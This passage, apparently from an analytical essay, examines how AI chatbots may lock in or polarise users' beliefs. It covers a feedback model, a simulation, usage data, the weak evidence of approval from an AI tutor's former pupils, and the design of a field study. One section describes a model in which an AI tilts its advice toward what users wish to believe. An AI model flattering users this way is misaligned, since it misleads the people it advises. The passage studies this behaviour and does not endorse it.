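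Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives the chatbot's, where 1 means treating the other's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. With N − 1 users, lock-in occurs if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left side is the factor that multiplies the weight of old beliefs each time they pass from the users to the chatbot and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so old beliefs lose influence and new evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4. Early errors then gain weight exponentially, and new evidence, which accumulates at a steady rate, can't correct them.

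Qiu, He and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, because 100 users and weights just above 0.1 are enough to meet it. But whether it is met depends heavily on how the chatbot combines its users' beliefs. If it averages them, each of the 100 users gets a weight of 0.01, and lock-in happens only if users trust the chatbot more than themselves (λ₂ above 1). The researchers acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and independent sources of knowledge could also prevent lock-in. The model leaves out conversations between users, who could correct each other or spread the error further.

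The researchers also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and an authority that summarized their views. Over repeated rounds on four political and social topics, the simulated people converged on a position near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but not that people would behave this way, because the same small model played every part, was told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence.

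The team also analyzed real users' messages in 837,989 conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend in variety turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. A separate analysis of the heaviest users showed a fall on all six measures after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

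The team describes this evidence as preliminary. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its newer training data, and it may change what people use the site for. The variety of concepts in people's questions also differs from the variety of their opinions, since a hundred students who ask about the same essay topic can all disagree about it.

### A model of advice that pleases the user

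*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) offers a theory that predicts polarization instead. In the model, the AI has more information than the user about some relevant fact, and its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect this tilt can correct for it, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who underestimate it mistake flattery for information, and their political preferences start to distort their factual beliefs.

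In this model, the distortion matters most when people's hopes and beliefs differ. For example, a student may want rent control to work but suspect that it doesn't. A tilted answer could persuade her that it does, but would have less effect on a student who already believes it works. Better-informed people get more accurate advice, so teaching a subject before students ask a chatbot about it might offer some protection.

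The main difference between the two theories' assumptions is that Egorov and Sonin's AI responds to each user's wishes, while the AI in the lock-in theory responds to all users' combined beliefs. Neither theory shows whether polarization or convergence would be stronger over a generation.

### When an AI's former pupils judge it

If schools used an AI tutor for twenty years and then asked its former pupils whether its aims were good, their approval would be weak evidence, because the tutor may have shaped the values they use to judge it.

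An invented example shows how weak former pupils' approval could be as evidence that an AI tutor's aims are good. Suppose that if the aims are good, 90% of both former pupils and people taught elsewhere approve of them. If the aims are bad, 85% of former pupils still approve, but only 20% of people taught elsewhere do. One former pupil's approval then multiplies the odds that the aims are good by 90/85, or about 1.06, while approval from one person taught elsewhere multiplies them by 90/20, or 4.5. Polling thousands of former pupils wouldn't solve the problem if the tutor had influenced them all in the same way.

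No published study appears to have tested whether people taught by an AI judge its aims more favorably than similar people it didn't teach. Some evidence suggests that using AI changes what people want from it. Kirk and colleagues found that people who had used friendlier versions of an AI for a month were 5.8 points out of 100 more interested in future AI companionship. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which reports on a 28-day trial of daily ChatGPT use, concludes that emotional support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose it. Both findings are about companionship and support, not moral or political aims.

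Developers already face a version of this problem. Qiu, He and colleagues point out that current training methods treat people's ratings as independent of the model, although raters may have been using similar models for years. Similarly, a government that teaches pupils to trust its officials, as China's did, can't learn much from that trust.

One possible check is to compare people who had an AI's help with people who didn't. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) does this for an AI that helped people reflect before a group discussion. The researchers accept that people may have changed their opinions because they reflected or because the AI steered them. They are somewhat reassured that people in the other conditions, who didn't have this help, had changed their opinions about as much by the end.

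That check requires people whom the AI hasn't influenced, and there may be none left after a generation. Schools could prepare by having parents, teachers and pupils write down what they expect of a tutor before anyone uses it, then comparing its later behavior with those standards. The tutor wouldn't have influenced the standards, though people would still disagree about whether they were right.

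### A study that could help

Researchers could randomly assign schools to different AI tutors, such as ordinary tutors from two companies and one designed to present several sides of an issue. Surveying the pupils' opinions every year, including after they leave school, would show whether any difference between the groups grows, levels off or disappears. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a research proposal without results, suggests a longitudinal field experiment on AI use and political views.

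The shifts may be as small as the d = 0.14 for GPT-4o's default history summaries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.14^2} \approx 800 \text{ students}$$

This assumes that students' opinions are independent of each other, but classmates share teachers and friends. If each school contributes one class of 25 and the correlation between classmates' opinions is 0.05, each group has to be 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 times as large, or about 1,760 students in 71 classes. With 100 students per school and the same correlation among all of them, each group would need nearly 4,800 students. These figures count only students who stay to the end. If 30% drop out, a group that needs 1,760 has to start with about 2,500. Surveying students before the tutors arrive would reduce the numbers needed,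 because researchers could allow for existing differences.

Detecting convergence could require an even larger study. With 800 independent students per group, researchers could detect a fall of about 9% in the standard deviation of opinions. Detecting a 5% fall would require about 3,000 per group, before adjusting for students being grouped in classes.

The biggest weakness of this design is that the tutors may be too similar. If they all moved pupils by 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction, comparing them would show no difference. To detect that shared effect, some schools would have to postpone AI tutoring altogether, and even their pupils could use a chatbot at home. The study would then measure the effect of adding a tutor at school, which is smaller than the effect of growing up with AI but is relevant to a decision schools can make.
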